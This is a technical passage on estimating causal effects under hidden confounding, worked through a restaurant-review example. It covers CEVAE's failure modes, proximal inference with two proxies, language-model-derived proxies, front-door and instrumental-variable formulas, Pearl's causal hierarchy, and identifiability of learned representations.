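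CEVAE assumes a causal graph in which the hidden confounder z affects the proxies x, the treatment t and the outcome y. The treatment also affects the outcome, but the proxies affect neither the treatment nor the outcome. An analyst who instead assumes that the proxies are the confounders can estimate a quite different treatment effect from the same data.

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. An encoder turns each example into a probability distribution q over values of z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the example from z. In CEVAE the decoder follows the graph, with separate parts for the proxies, the treatment and the outcome. Training maximises

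$$\sum_i \Big( E_{q(z \mid x_i,t_i,y_i)}\big[\log p(x_i \mid z) + \log p(t_i \mid z) + \log p(y_i \mid z,t_i)\big] - \text{KL}\big[q(z \mid x_i,t_i,y_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big]\Big)$$

The terms in the first bracket reward accurate reconstruction. The last term penalises the encoder for moving away from p(z), a standard bell curve fixed in advance. After training, the analyst applies the back-door formula to the latent variable, using p(z) as the weights.

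Louizos and colleagues proved that the model gives the right effect if it recovers the joint distribution of z, x, t and y. However, the training objective measures only how well the model fits x, t and y, and models with different versions of z can fit them equally well.

### When the autoencoder finds the right effect

Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested whether CEVAE's estimate approaches the correct effect as the amount of data grows. They began with cases where other researchers had already derived an exact formula for computing the effect from two proxies. The next section explains this formula.

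When every variable was normally distributed and every relation linear, CEVAE's estimates converged on the correct effect, even with three-layer networks and ten latent dimensions, although the true confounder had only one. The exact formula was more accurate than CEVAE at any given sample size. Rissanen and Marttinen proved that a linear CEVAE with one latent dimension is correct if training reaches the optimum of its objective with unlimited data.

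When a linear version had a second, unneeded latent dimension, training from some starting points ended with one dimension reconstructing the proxies and the other helping to reconstruct the treatment and the outcome. The estimated effect was then wrong, but the objective was indistinguishable from that of a model with the correct effect, so an analyst could not use it to choose between the two.

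Random starting points rarely led to this result, because variational autoencoders tend to stop using unnecessary latent dimensions. Engineers usually consider this tendency, called posterior collapse, a defect, but when Rissanen and Marttinen suppressed it in a linear model with ten latent dimensions, the estimates became biased.

They next made every variable binary, including the confounder, as restaurant type is in the reviews. The exact formula's estimate approached the true effect as the sample grew. CEVAE gave reasonable estimates but levelled off at the wrong value, because its latent variable was normally distributed and the confounder was binary. A version with a binary latent variable could find the correct effect, though on some datasets training got stuck at a poor solution. The analyst therefore has to know what kind of variable the hidden confounder is, although CEVAE was supposed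 to work without that knowledge.

### When the proxies take over

A model can also have too few latent dimensions. Rissanen and Marttinen added a third proxy, made of strong, irrelevant noise, and mixed it with the other two. With one latent dimension, the model encoded the noise and got the effect wrong, but with two it could also encode the confounder.

The model failed more seriously when they gave it near-copies of the two original proxies, as if the site had stored its price column twice with small rounding errors. The objective then gives about twice as much weight to reconstructing the proxies, so the latent variable comes to represent the proxies instead of the confounder behind them. The estimate converged to that of an ordinary regression adjusting for the proxies, which removes only part of the confounding. They proved that, with exact copies and two latent dimensions, the objective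 can grow without limit while the estimate moves towards this wrong value.

Halving the weight on the proxies corrected the estimate because it cancelled the duplication. Lower weights made the estimate wrong again, and as the weight approached zero, the proxies stopped influencing the model and its estimate became the raw association between treatment and outcome. In real data, the proxies are correlated for many reasons besides the confounder, and nobody knows how much of the objective is duplication.

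Rissanen and Marttinen found the same pattern with real covariates from a study of 747 premature infants. They hid one covariate to serve as the confounder, generated the treatment and outcome from it, and enlarged the dataset with a separate model. CEVAE's estimates again approached the one obtained by adjusting directly for the proxies, and no single weight made them all correct. These data may not contain enough information to identify the effect at all, so the failure may not be due to CEVAE alone.

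In their last experiment with proxy weights, Rissanen and Marttinen used images of handwritten digits and one simple numerical measurement as proxies. With the standard objective, the estimates had not settled after 500 passes through the data, probably because the image reconstruction error outweighed the other terms. Multiplying the image term by 0.05 gave almost exactly the right effect, while 0.1 and 0.01 did not. They could tell which weight was right because they had generated the outcomes themselves.

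## What can be gained from imperfect measurements of the hidden confounder?

The causal effect variational autoencoder needs proxies, and much ordinary matching implicitly depends on them too. Recorded income or illness severity is usually only a rough measurement of what drove the treatment. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, go further and treat recorded covariates as at best proxies of the real confounding mechanisms.

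### Matching on the proxy itself

Suppose the restaurant site never recorded restaurant type, but a program predicts it from photographs of each restaurant. The program is right 90% of the time for both types, and its mistakes are unrelated to the word and the label. An analyst matches reviews on the predicted type.

| | Reviews | Really fast food | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fast food, with "drive-thru" | 370 | 360 (97%) | 255 (68.9%) |
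| Flagged as fast food, without it | 130 | 90 (69%) | 75 (57.7%) |
| Not flagged, with "drive-thru" | 130 | 40 (31%) | 55 (42.3%) |
| Not flagged, without it | 370 | 10 (3%) | 115 (31.1%) |

Reviews with the word are negative more often than reviews without it, by 11.2 percentage points among both flagged and unflagged reviews. Matching on a detector that is right 90% of the time therefore leaves 11 points of the original 24-point gap. A balance check would pass, because the two groups have the same detector answers after matching. But among the flagged reviews, 97% of those with the word are actually about fast food, compared with 69% of those without it. A detector that was right 70% of the time would leave 21 points, and one that was right 99% of the time would still leave 1.5.

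According to *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016), adjusting for a two-valued proxy like this one generally reduces the bias but can't eliminate it. If the confounder has more than two values, even a reduction is guaranteed only under further conditions.

### How a second proxy helps

Miao and colleagues proved that two proxies can be enough to remove the bias completely. Call them Z and W. Their conditions are:

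1. Among examples with the same confounder and the same treatment, Z is unrelated to the outcome.
2. Among examples with the same confounder, W is unrelated to both the treatment and Z.
3. Within each treatment group, the distribution of W changes enough with Z for a certain matrix to have an inverse.

*Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. People who look after their health are more likely to get a flu shot and less likely to be hospitalized with flu. Annual check-ups could serve as Z, since they reflect the same habits but should not prevent flu. Hospital stays for injuries could serve as W, since a flu shot doesn't prevent injuries.

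In the reviews, let Z be the detector's answer and let W be whether the restaurant has a children's menu, as 80% of fast-food places and 20% of the others do. The analyst sees this:

| | Children's menu | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| With "drive-thru", flagged | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| With "drive-thru", not flagged | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Without it, flagged | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| Without it, not flagged | 21.6% | 31.1% |

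The formula for the negative rate if every review had treatment t is

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = P(y \mid Z, t)\; P(W \mid Z, t)^{-1}\; P(W)$$

Here P(y | Z, t) is a row with one negative rate for each value of Z, P(W | Z, t) is a matrix with one column for each value of Z, and P(W) is a column with the overall frequencies of W. Half of all the reviews concern restaurants with a children's menu, so for reviews with the word the formula gives

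$$\begin{pmatrix}0.689 & 0.423\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.784 & 0.385\\ 0.216 & 0.615\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = 0.689 \times 0.289 + 0.423 \times 0.711 = 0.50$$

Without the word, the weights swap, and the result is 0.577 × 0.711 + 0.311 × 0.289 = 0.50. The estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Matching on the detector alone produces the 11 points because it gives each pair of rates equal weights.

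The share of reviews with a children's menu (the menu rate) can be used to track the share of fast food. In any group of reviews, the menu rate and the negative rate both rise linearly with the share of fast food. Among reviews with the word, the negative rate rises by two percentage points for every three-point rise in the menu rate. The menu rate across the whole site is 50%, so the analyst reads the negative rate off the line at 50%, then does the same for reviews without the word, using a line through their own two points. The analyst doesn't need to know how common children's menus are in fast-food places, because the two groups only have to be compared at the same menu rate. An earlier method by Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl had to work out those frequencies first.

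All four rows of the table lie on one line, as they should if the word has no effect. Miao and colleagues turn this into a significance test, which can work with only one proxy. If we grouped reviews by whether a word appears never, once or several times, the three groups would give three points, and a real effect would usually move them off a single line. With two groups and one proxy, the test can't detect an effect, because any two points lie on a line.

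### The conditions that no data can check

An analyst can check only the third condition. It fails in the reviews if the detector's answer is unrelated to whether a place has a children's menu. A near failure is also a problem because the formula divides by the difference in menu rates between flagged and unflagged reviews, which is then close to zero. If 55% of fast-food places and 45% of the others had a children's menu, that difference would be 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 5 points in a sample of 1,000 reviews. For continuous proxies, the line becomes a curve that solves an integral equation. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, warns that small errors in the data can then produce large errors in the solution.

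The first two conditions concern reviews of the same restaurant type, but nobody recorded the type. Suppose the site fills in the children's menu column from each review's text, and the word "drive-thru" makes a "yes" 10 percentage points more likely for either type of restaurant. The formula then gives 46.7% with the word and 53.3% without it, so a harmless word appears to make reviews more positive.

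Suppose W is a copy of the detector's answer. The third condition, the only one we can check, then holds as well as it can, but another condition fails completely. The formula reduces to matching on the detector, so the 11 points come back.

The proxies also need to take enough different values. If there were three types of restaurant, two yes-or-no proxies would not identify the effect. Xie and colleagues show that in linear models the estimate stays biased when there are fewer proxies of each kind than hidden confounders.

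### Proxies from two pieces of text

The main practical obstacle is finding two variables that meet these conditions. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, discuss a study of stroke drugs in which the hidden confounder is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Shortness of breath seems a reasonable proxy, but it may influence the doctor's choice of drug, slow the healing of clots, and arise from palpitations, which the analyst wanted to use as the other proxy.

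They propose making the proxies from text instead. The analyst takes two separate documents about each patient, such as a nurse's notes and a heart-scan report, both written before treatment. One language model reads the first document and predicts whether the patient has the medical condition, and a different model does the same with the second. Both models are zero-shot, meaning that they classify without labelled examples. The two predictions become W and Z. If both came from one document, an odd phrase in it could mislead both models, and the second condition would fail.

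Chen and colleagues first tested this on simulated data in which a few numbers replaced each text and the true effect was 1.3. One of the two classifiers had trained on the true confounder, so it was not really zero-shot. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the two proxies are associated, and 1 means they are unrelated.

| Proxies | Estimated effect | Bias | Odds ratio between proxies (95% interval) |
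|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, one model | 1.304 | .004 | 1.35 to 1.42 |
| Separate texts, two models | 1.343 | .043 | 1.82 to 1.94 |
| Same text, one model | 1.430 | .130 | about 10¹⁶ |
| Same text, two models | 1.407 | .107 | 7.9 to 8.4 |

Chen and colleagues use the odds ratio between the proxies as a check. If it is close to 1, at least one proxy probably carries little information about the confounder. If it is very high, the proxies are probably related through something besides the confounder. The analyst goes ahead only if the whole confidence interval for the odds ratio lies between 1 and an upper limit, which Chen and colleagues set at 2.

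A harder test used real notes and diagnoses from intensive care, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The language models were FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis, note type and number of models, only two passed the check. Both used two models and gave estimates close to the true effect. The other combinations often gave biased estimates. In one that failed, some patients had lung cancer, which influenced both documents but was not among the recorded variables. In another, the models classified high blood pressure correctly only 49% and 52% of the time, worse than always answering "no".

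The proxies that passed were not accurate either. For coronary artery disease, one model found 28% of the patients who had it and the other found 15%. The method still works as long as the mistakes are unrelated, though weak proxies widen the confidence interval.

But the check also rejects good proxies. The detector and the children's menu meet every condition, yet their odds ratio is 8.1, about the same as for the invalid pair in the table's last row. A limit of 2 suits weak proxies. An analyst who expects accurate ones has to set it higher, which lets through more pairs with shared errors. Chen and colleagues leave the analyst to choose the limit using knowledge of the subject.

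### When nobody knows which proxies are valid

Several recent methods try to work with a mixture of valid and invalid proxies. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) requires the analyst to know only the minimum number of treatment-side proxies (Z) that are valid. Valid outcome-side proxies (W) may be easier to find, because a variable measured before the treatment cannot be an effect of it.

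Jung's method again relies on balance. It divides the proxies into blocks, sets one block aside, and learns a summary of the others that makes the treated and untreated groups alike on the block it set aside. It then adjusts for the summary, repeats the process for different blocks, and reports the estimate that comes up most often. In simulations where the proxies were images and the true effect was 1, the average error was 0.019, compared with 0.31 for adjusting for all the proxies directly. On data with real covariates, methods that need to know each proxy's role did well when Jung gave them the right roles and much worse with the wrong ones.

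This approach still relies on an untestable assumption, but a different one. A block is valid only if it carries no extra information about the treatment and reflects everything about the confounder that matters for the outcome. The right answer must also come from more choices of block than any single wrong answer does.

### Correcting a predicted confounder

Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, have a more modest aim. As in their earlier work, they want a text classifier that keeps working when the confounder's relation to the label changes, but now a second classifier has to predict the confounder. Its errors make the confounder look less related to the label than it is, so the back-door adjustment corrects too little.

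They estimate the true correlation r from the observed correlation r′:

$$r = r'\sqrt{1 + \frac{V_e}{V_z}}$$

V_e is the variance of the guessing errors, measured on separate data where the confounder is known, and V_z is the variance of the confounder. In the reviews, the detector's answer has a correlation of 0.32 with the label, V_e is 0.09 and V_z is 0.16. The formula therefore gives 0.32 × 1.25 = 0.40, which equals the correlation between the real restaurant type and the label. A program then changes some guesses until their correlation with the label reaches this estimate, keeping the guesses as probable as it can according to the second classifier.

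Restoring the correlation does not by itself correct the guesses. The method also needs a classifier that tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the reviews, the program would have to change 40 of the 1,000 guesses. If the detector's confidence were unrelated to its errors, only about 8 of those changes would be correct, and the spurious gap would fall from 11.2 points to 7.5.

On their earlier Twitter task, where gender is the confounder, the gender classifier had an F1 of .78. The correction raised the main classifier's F1 by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, close to what true gender labels achieved. Discarding the tweeters whose gender was uncertain added at most a few points. When the gender classifier's F1 fell below about .65, the correction did more harm than good.

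Language models now produce many such labels. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) warn that even labels with over 90% accuracy can badly bias a later analysis. The usual remedy is to have people label a random subset accurately and use it to correct the rest. Egami and Shin instead combine at least three imperfect labels, for example from different language models. If the labels' mistakes are unrelated, three labels are enough to work out how often each one is wrong. But some texts are hard for every model, which makes the mistakes related. Their method allows for this as long as recorded features of the text, such as an embedding, account for the shared difficulty. With more than three labels, researchers can partly test this assumption.

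### Tens of thousands of rough measurements

With medical records, another approach is to adjust for everything recorded before treatment, in the hope that the hidden confounder has left traces throughout the record. If five detectors of the confounder were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would be right 99% of the time, and matching on it would leave a gap of 1.2 points. The gap would be 11 points if the detectors always made the same mistakes.

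*Adjusting for Indirectly Measured Confounding Using Large-Scale Propensity Score*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses a penalised logistic regression on more than 60,000 variables to adjust for a hidden confounder. They prove that this removes the confounding if the recorded variables determine the hidden confounder exactly. The deconfounder needs the same pinpointing condition, but here the condition need not destroy overlap, because the recorded variables could reveal every restaurant's type and still leave reviews with and without the word for each type. If the variables determine the confounder only roughly, the estimate lies between the true effect and the estimate that ignores the hidden confounder, provided that the confounder pushes treatment and outcome each steadily in one direction and the measurement errors are well behaved.

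A test on real records compared two blood-pressure drugs after removing every variable related to type 2 diabetes, a known confounder. For chronic kidney disease, a propensity score built from variables chosen by experts gave a hazard ratio of 0.86 with the diabetes variables and 0.77 without them. The large-scale score moved less, from 0.89 to 0.84. The other variables therefore made up for part of the missing information, though nobody knows the true hazard ratio. Diabetes is a favourable case because it affects much of a patient's record. A confounder such as a patient's trust in doctors might leave far fewer traces there.

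### One proxy and a known error rate

A single proxy can be enough if we know its error rates. Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time. It flags 255 of the 310 negative reviews that contain "drive-thru". If F of the 310 are really about fast food, it should flag 0.9F + 0.1(310 − F), so F = (255 − 31)/0.8 = 280. The same calculation gives 120 fast-food reviews among the positive reviews with the word, and 70 and 30 among the negative and positive reviews without it. These are the true counts from the first section, so the ordinary back-door formula gives an effect of zero.

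*Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, April 2026) extended this to continuous confounders. Its method needs no second proxy, but it requires us to know the full distribution of the measurement error. The proxy must equal a function of the confounder plus independent noise, and the function must give different values for different values of the confounder. The method fails, for instance, if the proxy records only the square of a quantity that can be positive or negative. The proxy must have at least as many dimensions as the confounder, and it must be unrelated to the treatment and the outcome once we know the confounder. Not every noise distribution is suitable, but most familiar ones are, including the normal.

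Their method trains a neural network to generate proxy values from the treatment and outcome, with the known noise added at the end. The analyst then adjusts for the network's output before the noise is added, in place of the confounder. In simulations and on measurements from a computer-controlled light tunnel, the errors were close to those from adjusting for the real confounder. For the tunnel, the researchers estimated the noise in a separate experiment with the confounder set to zero. A version that learns the size of the noise from the same data did worse when the noise in the tunnel was large, and it has no theoretical guarantee.

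Vollmer and colleagues point out that the error distribution is known for the United States census, because the Census Bureau deliberately adds noise to protect people's privacy. Elsewhere, a small mistake about the error rate changes the corrected estimate a great deal. The estimate would be 7 points if we believed the detector was right 95% of the time, and −14 if we believed 85%. The 1,000 reviews fit all three accuracies equally well. Checking 100 restaurants in person and finding the detector correct for 90 of them could hardly rule out either 85% or 95%.

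## What would a structural causal model have to supply?

Every remedy for a hidden confounder so far has needed something the data could not provide, such as the detector's error rate or the claim that the errors in two proxies are unrelated. With a structural causal model, an analyst can write down all such assumptions and work out which effects follow from them.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by its variables of interest, its background variables (which the model does not explain), a function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background. Each function computes its variable from the others and the background. The world in which "drive-thru" has no effect needs two functions:

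$$T = 1 \text{ if } \varepsilon_T < 0.2 + 0.6\,U, \qquad Y = 1 \text{ if } \varepsilon_Y < 0.3 + 0.4\,U$$

U is 1 for fast food and 0 otherwise, each with probability 0.5, and ε_T and ε_Y are random numbers between 0 and 1. In the world where the word has a real effect, T is 1 if ε_T is below 0.5, and Y is 1 if ε_Y is below 0.38 + 0.24T.

The analyst works out what an intervention would do by replacing the function for T with a constant and keeping the other functions unchanged. In the no-effect world, the function for Y doesn't contain T, so the labels don't change. In the other world, the intervention raises the negative rate from 38% to 62%.

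### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about what we can infer from one observation about another. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* gives the example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about what would happen if somebody acted, for instance by doubling the price. Counterfactual questions are about a particular past case, such as whether aspirin stopped a headache. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs association with supervised learning, and intervention with bandit algorithms, which learn by trying actions and seeing the results.

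Bareinboim and colleagues invent a drug that appears to help at the observational level but does harm at the interventional level. A quarter of the patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with that symptom. Treated patients survive if they are resistant and die if they are not. Most treated patients are resistant, so 74% of them survive, compared with 32% of the untreated. But if doctors gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would.

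At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and about 89% of the untreated patients who lived would have died with it. The doctors chose well which patients to treat, although giving the drug to everyone would be disastrous.

In this example, an analyst could still calculate the 25% and the 40% from the records alone by applying the back-door formula to blood pressure. This works because resistance influences the doctors only through blood pressure, which we know from the model, not from the records.

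### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer the questions of a higher one. The second level would "collapse" into the first if every model that produced the same observational data as the true model also gave the same results for every intervention. The theorem states that the models for which any level collapses into a lower one have measure zero. Roughly, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero chance of being one of them.

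The result is stronger for observation and intervention, where this collapse never happens. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by building a rival for any given model. If the recorded variables are related, the rival has one hidden variable that drives them all, and none of them affects another. If they are unrelated, the rival contains an effect that does not show in the data. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, half recover, and the two are unrelated. The drug may do nothing. Or it may be able to cure a quarter of all patients, but doctors never give it to those people. Giving it to everybody would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also concludes that the collapse never happens, by a different route.

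Randomised experiments have a similar limit. If half the patients die with the drug and half die without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. No trial, however large, can distinguish these cases, although a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first and would have lived without the drug in the second.

Causal inference from observational data is still possible under the theorem, but the analyst has to add assumptions. These usually take the form of a causal graph, which records only which variables each function depends on. Some algorithms can learn the graph from data, but usually only part of it. For example, if X affects Z and Z affects Y, the data can look exactly as they would if Y affected Z and Z affected X, but changing X affects Y only in the first case.

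### Why a neural network does not escape

A neural network large enough to approximate any function may still not find the true model, however much data it has. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced each function in a structural causal model with a neural network. They proved that these neural causal models can reproduce any structural causal model's answers at all three levels, at least for variables with finitely many values, and that the hierarchy theorem still applies to them in full. One setting of the weights gives the no-effect world and another gives the real-effect world. Both fit the reviews perfectly, and nothing in the training objective favours the right one.

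The researchers therefore build the graph into the networks. The graph determines which variables feed into each network and which networks share a hidden input. The networks for the word and the label must share one if a confounder may influence both. Xia and colleagues proved that an effect is identifiable with these restricted networks if and only if some method can identify it from the graph and the data.

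As a test, the program trains two copies of the model on the same data, pushing the effect as high as it can in one and as low as it can in the other. If the copies end up with the same effect, the graph and the data determine it. If only the word and the label are recorded and the graph includes a possible confounder, perfectly trained copies would reach effects of +62 and −38 points, the ends of Manski's range.

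Xia and colleagues tried this on eight small graphs. In the four where the effect is identifiable, the gap between the copies slowly closed. In the other four, it opened quickly and stayed open. An ordinary generative model, trained without the graph, also fit the data in the four identifiable cases, but it got the effect wrong in three of them. It got the fourth right because observing and intervening happen to give the same answer there.

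The test assumes the graph is correct. If the analyst leaves out the hidden input that the word and the label share, the copies agree perfectly on 24 points in both worlds. Xia and colleagues note that every effect is identifiable if we assume there are no hidden confounders.

### A recorded step between the word and the label

To see what the right graph can provide, suppose the site's staff assign the labels without reading the reviews. They see each reviewer's star rating and a "fast food" tag. A program adds the tag based only on whether a review contains "drive-thru", tagging 90% of the reviews that do and 10% of those that don't. The word can then affect the label only through the tag, M, while restaurant type is still hidden and may influence both the word and the star rating.

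Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, showed that the effect is identifiable in such a case. If somebody sets the word to t, the tag follows its usual rates for that word, and the mix of restaurant types stays as it was:

$$P(Y \mid do(t)) = \sum_m P(m \mid t) \sum_u P(Y \mid m, u)\,P(u)$$

The inner sum contains the hidden u. To get rid of it, split the reviews by whether they really contain the word (t′):

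$$\sum_u P(Y \mid m,u)\,P(u) = \sum_{t'} P(t') \sum_u P(Y \mid m,u)\,P(u \mid t') = \sum_{t'} P(t')\,P(Y \mid m, t')$$

The last equality depends on two arrows that are missing from the graph. Nothing runs from restaurant type to the tag, so once we know whether the word is there, the tag gives no further information about the type. And nothing runs from the word straight to the label, so once we know the tag and the type, the word is irrelevant. Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

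$$P(Y \mid do(t)) = \sum_m P(m \mid t) \sum_{t'} P(Y \mid m, t')\,P(t')$$

In the no-effect world, the staff ignore the tag. In the real-effect world, all restaurants are alike and the tag influences the staff, who mark 65% of tagged reviews and 35% of untagged reviews as negative.

| | Reviews | Negative, no-effect world | Negative, real-effect world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and tag | 450 | 62% | 65% |
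| Word, no tag | 50 | 62% | 35% |
| Tag, no word | 50 | 38% | 65% |
| Neither | 450 | 38% | 35% |

The two worlds can be told apart only with the tag column. In the no-effect world, the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.50 for both tagged and untagged reviews. The negative rate is then 50% with or without the word, so the effect is zero.

In the real-effect world, the inner sum is 0.65 for tagged reviews and 0.35 for the rest. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62 with the word and 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.38 without it, so the effect is 24 percentage points. Both answers are right, even though nobody has recorded or guessed the restaurant type.

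The formula also works when the tag and fast food both raise the negative rate. Suppose the tag adds 15 points and fast food adds 20. The plain comparison again gives 24 points (0.8 × 15 + 0.6 × 20), and the formula gives 12, the part due to the word.

This estimate is less precise than the plain comparison because it depends heavily on the two small groups of 50. With 1,000 reviews, its standard error is about 4 points instead of 3. If the program tagged every review containing the word and no others, those two groups would be empty and the formula couldn't produce an estimate.

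The formula also fails if either missing arrow is really there. If the staff read the reviews, are swayed 24 points by the word itself and ignore the tag, the data match the no-effect column of the table exactly, so the formula gives zero when the true effect is 24 points. If the tag instead comes from the photograph detector, which responds to the restaurant and not to the word, the formula gives 12.8 points for a word with no effect. The hierarchy theorem therefore still applies. Using the tag replaces the untestable assumption that there is no hidden confounder with another untestable assumption, that the hidden confounder doesn't affect the tag and the word affects the staff only through the tag. In some cases this is much easier to believe.

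Pearl's example is smoking. Tar in the lungs is the recorded step between smoking and cancer, and an unrecorded gene might cause both the craving to smoke and the cancer. The example is a good illustration, but its application to real smoking is doubtful because smoke could also cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar.

For other graphs, Pearl devised the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain *do*. Later researchers proved that the rules are complete, so if they cannot express an effect as a formula that uses only the recorded data, no such formula exists. In that case, if the graph is correct, collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

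### Instrumental variables

An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, has no other way to influence the outcome, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. The app that suggested the word "drive-thru" to a random half of reviewers is one. Matching on that suggestion made the bias worse, but using it as an instrument removes the bias:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{E[Y \mid \text{suggestion}] - E[Y \mid \text{no suggestion}]}{E[T \mid \text{suggestion}] - E[T \mid \text{no suggestion}]}$$

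The suggestion raises use of the word from 32% of reviews to 68%, a difference of 36 points. If the word has no effect, half the reviews are negative in both groups, and the ratio is 0/36. If the word has an effect of 24 points, the negative rates differ by 8.6 points, and the ratio is 8.6/36, or 24%.

The graph alone is not quite enough to determine the effect. The instrument graph was one of the four for which Xia and colleagues' two copies kept giving different answers. If the word has the same effect on every review, the ratio equals that effect. If the effect varies, the ratio is the average effect among reviewers who use the word only because the app suggested it, as long as the suggestion doesn't put anybody off using it. Even a small direct effect of the suggestion on reviews also distorts the ratio a good deal. If the suggestion annoyed people and made reviews 5 points more negative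 by itself, the ratio would show a spurious effect of 14 points.

### A prompting method that relies on the front-door formula

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) applied the front-door formula to language models. The treatment is the query, the outcome is the model's answer, and the recorded step between them is the model's written reasoning. The hidden confounder stands for the biases a model picks up in training.

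The method uses the model to generate nine short sketches of reasoning and sorts them into four clusters. The share of sketches in each cluster estimates the probability of that line of reasoning. For the most central sketch in each cluster, it builds a new prompt with two similar worked examples and collects three answers. It then weights each of the twelve answers by the size of its cluster and chooses the answer with the highest total weight. For questions that come with background documents, a variant of the formula also conditions on the documents.

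On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, GPT-3.5-turbo gave exactly the right answer 61.3% of the time with this method, compared with 57.1% for an earlier front-door method and 54.7% for a majority vote over ordinary chains of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, the earlier front-door method did better, scoring 84.2% against 81.5% for this one. All three models tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

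Li and colleagues defend assuming a single hidden confounder by observing that models often begin their reasoning well and go wrong at the last step, which suggests one dominant bias. I don't think the number of hidden confounders matters, though.

Several hidden factors can formally be treated as one factor with more values, so the front-door formula allows any number of them. But none of them may influence the reasoning except through the query. Li and colleagues' motivation is that models sometimes settle on an answer and then produce reasoning to justify it, and in those cases the bias shapes the reasoning too. The formula also requires the query to affect the answer only through the reasoning, but the model can still see the query when it answers.

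There is a further problem in the arithmetic. The front-door formula removes confounding by averaging over t′, the other values that the treatment could have had. Li and colleagues drop this average on the ground that the query is fixed. What remains is

$$\sum_r P(r \mid Q)\,P(A \mid r, Q) = P(A \mid Q)$$

which is the plain association between query and answer. The same step in the reviews gives 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.62 with the word and 0.38 without it, and the spurious 24 points return. The worked examples in the new prompts change the model's answers, but they do not restore the missing average.

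It is also doubtful that there was any confounding to remove. Whoever runs a trained model can type any prompt, and nothing inside the model influences that choice. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proves that the observational, interventional and counterfactual levels coincide for a language model when one conditions only on the variable at the root of its graph, so observing a prompt and setting it give the same distribution of answers. The confounding was in the training text, and once the model has learned it, a biased answer is a real effect of the prompt on the model. The gains in accuracy may well be genuine, but varied sampling, well-chosen examples and weighted voting could explain them without any causal adjustment.

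### When the variables themselves have to be learned

The discussion so far has assumed that the variables are known. But a photograph of a restaurant is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes much. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables from such data. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to higher-level variables, so moving to them does not avoid the earlier limit. There is also a new difficulty, because the variables may not be recoverable at all.

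Suppose two independent factors determine each photograph: how cheap the restaurant is, c, and how bright the light was, b. Both follow a standard bell curve, and an unknown, reversible function g turns them into pixels. Recovering c and b from the pixels is called nonlinear independent component analysis. Now define

$$f_1 = \frac{c+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

f₁ and f₂ are also independent and also follow standard bell curves. A model that uses them, with a function that undoes the mixing and then applies g, produces exactly the same photographs, so no number of photographs can show which pair is the real one. If cheapness lowers ratings and brightness doesn't affect them, a predictor that kept only f₁, which mixes the two, would change its forecast whenever somebody turned on a lamp.

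The argument holds for any two independent continuous factors, not just those with bell curves. We can stretch the factors into bell curves, rotate them as above and undo the stretching, which gives a new pair with the original distributions. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the nonlinear problem has no unique solution for similar reasons. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models meant to separate such factors, and found that they could not pick out the good ones without some form of supervision.

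An auxiliary label can distinguish cheapness and brightness from the mixtures f₁ and f₂. Suppose the site records whether each photograph was taken by day or at night, and the variance of brightness is twice as large at night. Cheapness and brightness are still independent at night, but f₁ and f₂ now have a correlation of −0.33, which shows that they are mixtures. To rule out every nonlinear mixture of n factors, the standard theorems typically require a label with at least 2n + 1 values (five here), across which the factors' distributions change in sufficiently different ways.

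Even then, the analyst recovers the factors only up to their order and a one-to-one transformation of each, and so can't tell from the data which factor is cheapness or what one unit of it means. This is often tolerable because whether a factor affects ratings doesn't depend on its units, though the size of the effect per unit does.

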